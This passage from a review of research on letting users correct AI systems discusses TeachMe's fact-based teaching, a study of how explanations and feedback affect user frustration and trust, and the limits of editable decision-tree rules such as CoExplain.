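The researchers first simulated a user who supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6 to 77.0 percent on one dataset and from 73.6 to 75.9 percent on another. They then asked eight people from their own institute to correct the system on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. On 26 other questions, accuracy rose from 38 to 55 percent. The researchers had chosen five facts that TeachMe struggled with, and both the training questions and the 26 others depended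 on them, so the gain would be smaller on questions in general.

Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one of the seven, the question was which animal uses gills to breathe in water. TeachMe had correctly answered "salmon", but then it retrieved a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. This irrelevant statement shifted the scores just enough to change the answer to "penguins". A user who adds a true fact therefore cannot be sure what else it will affect, whereas anyone who edits a threshold in a decision tree can work out which cases will change.

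TeachMe's main difficulty was finding the right fact in its memory. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that it still got wrong after the simulated teaching. For 27 of them, the memory held the key fact but the search missed it. The memory held at most about 2,000 facts, and a public system could collect far more, including contradictory ones from users who disagree. The researchers did not build a way to resolve such conflicts.

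### Explanations without a way to respond

Many products show an explanation without letting users correct anything. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues studied how this affects people in two experiments with 180 participants each (*No Explainability without Accountability*, 2020). Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed a model that labelled 20 messages "hockey" or "baseball". Half saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Some could give no feedback, some could correct the labels, and others could name the words the model should rely on.

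The first experiment used a weak model that was right about 76 percent of the time. Explanations made people more frustrated with the model and less willing to trust or use it. The chance to give feedback had the opposite effects, so people who received explanations but could not give feedback had an especially bad experience. However, explanations increased frustration about as much for people who could give feedback as for those who could not. Participants' comments suggest they were annoyed mainly by how bad the model was, which the highlighted words made obvious.

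When the model was right about 94 percent of the time, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected users' frustration. People trusted this model less when they were asked for important words without seeing the model's own than when they had neither explanations nor a way to give feedback. In both experiments, nearly everyone thought being able to give feedback was important.

Many people also expected the model to correct itself. Of the 60 participants who could give no feedback to the weak model, 53 percent thought it would now correctly label a message it had got wrong before. One wrote that "these programs get better as they function". Only 13 percent explained that it had nothing to learn from. Smith-Renner and colleagues found no evidence that explanations encouraged this mistake, although they had suspected that explanations would do so by making the model seem to reflect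 on its errors. Users who think a model will improve anyway may not bother to report its errors.

The researchers applied the feedback only after the experiment. The corrected labels raised the weak model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on average, and the words raised it by 9.7. Feedback from people who had seen explanations was no more useful than feedback from people who had not. People already knew which words suggest hockey, so for this simple task they needed a way to give the model that information more than they needed an explanation.

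### What rules cost

Rules become harder to read as their number grows. Daly and colleagues note that a set of rules may have to become increasingly complex to match a machine learning model's accuracy. In the CoExplain study, each task used only four or five facts about each case, and the trees had at most four levels and 16 end points. A full tree with ten levels would have 1,024 end points. CoExplain could convert it into a network, but few people could foresee the effects of editing it. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing large models into parts that users edit separately, but nobody has yet tested this with CoExplain.

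Software can help people query a decision tree that is too large to read. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that works out what follows from conditions the user sets. In its example, a small tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the temperature of the room and the degrees added by a heater. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 °C, the tool can work out that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. This answers a range of what-if queries but does not change the tree. If the tree only imitates another model, the answers may be wrong about that model where the two differ.

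CoExplain's trees imitated their networks closely, agreeing with them on about 97 percent of cases, but roughly one decision in 30 still did not follow the displayed rules. Requiring a system to explain its answers in steps can also reduce its accuracy slightly. Before any teaching, TeachMe was right 72.6 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 75.2 percent when the same model answered directly without a proof.

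Writing good rules also takes knowledge that many users lack. Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues gave 14 students a simple rule editor. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, and many did not know where to set the thresholds. One asked what a normal resting blood pressure was. Others revised their rules repeatedly with little improvement, and one gave up after four rounds and started over. In the insulin experiment, rules helped people name the factor behind a piece of advice but not predict the advice, so people who can read a rule may still not be able to improve it.

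Expert users know more about their field, but they may still struggle to predict how a new rule will interact with hundreds of others. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues write that early attempts to have users debug rules, including TEIRESIAS, had limited success. An infectious disease specialist may recognize that a conclusion is wrong but not know whether to change the rule that produced it, add an exception, or correct an earlier rule it depends on.
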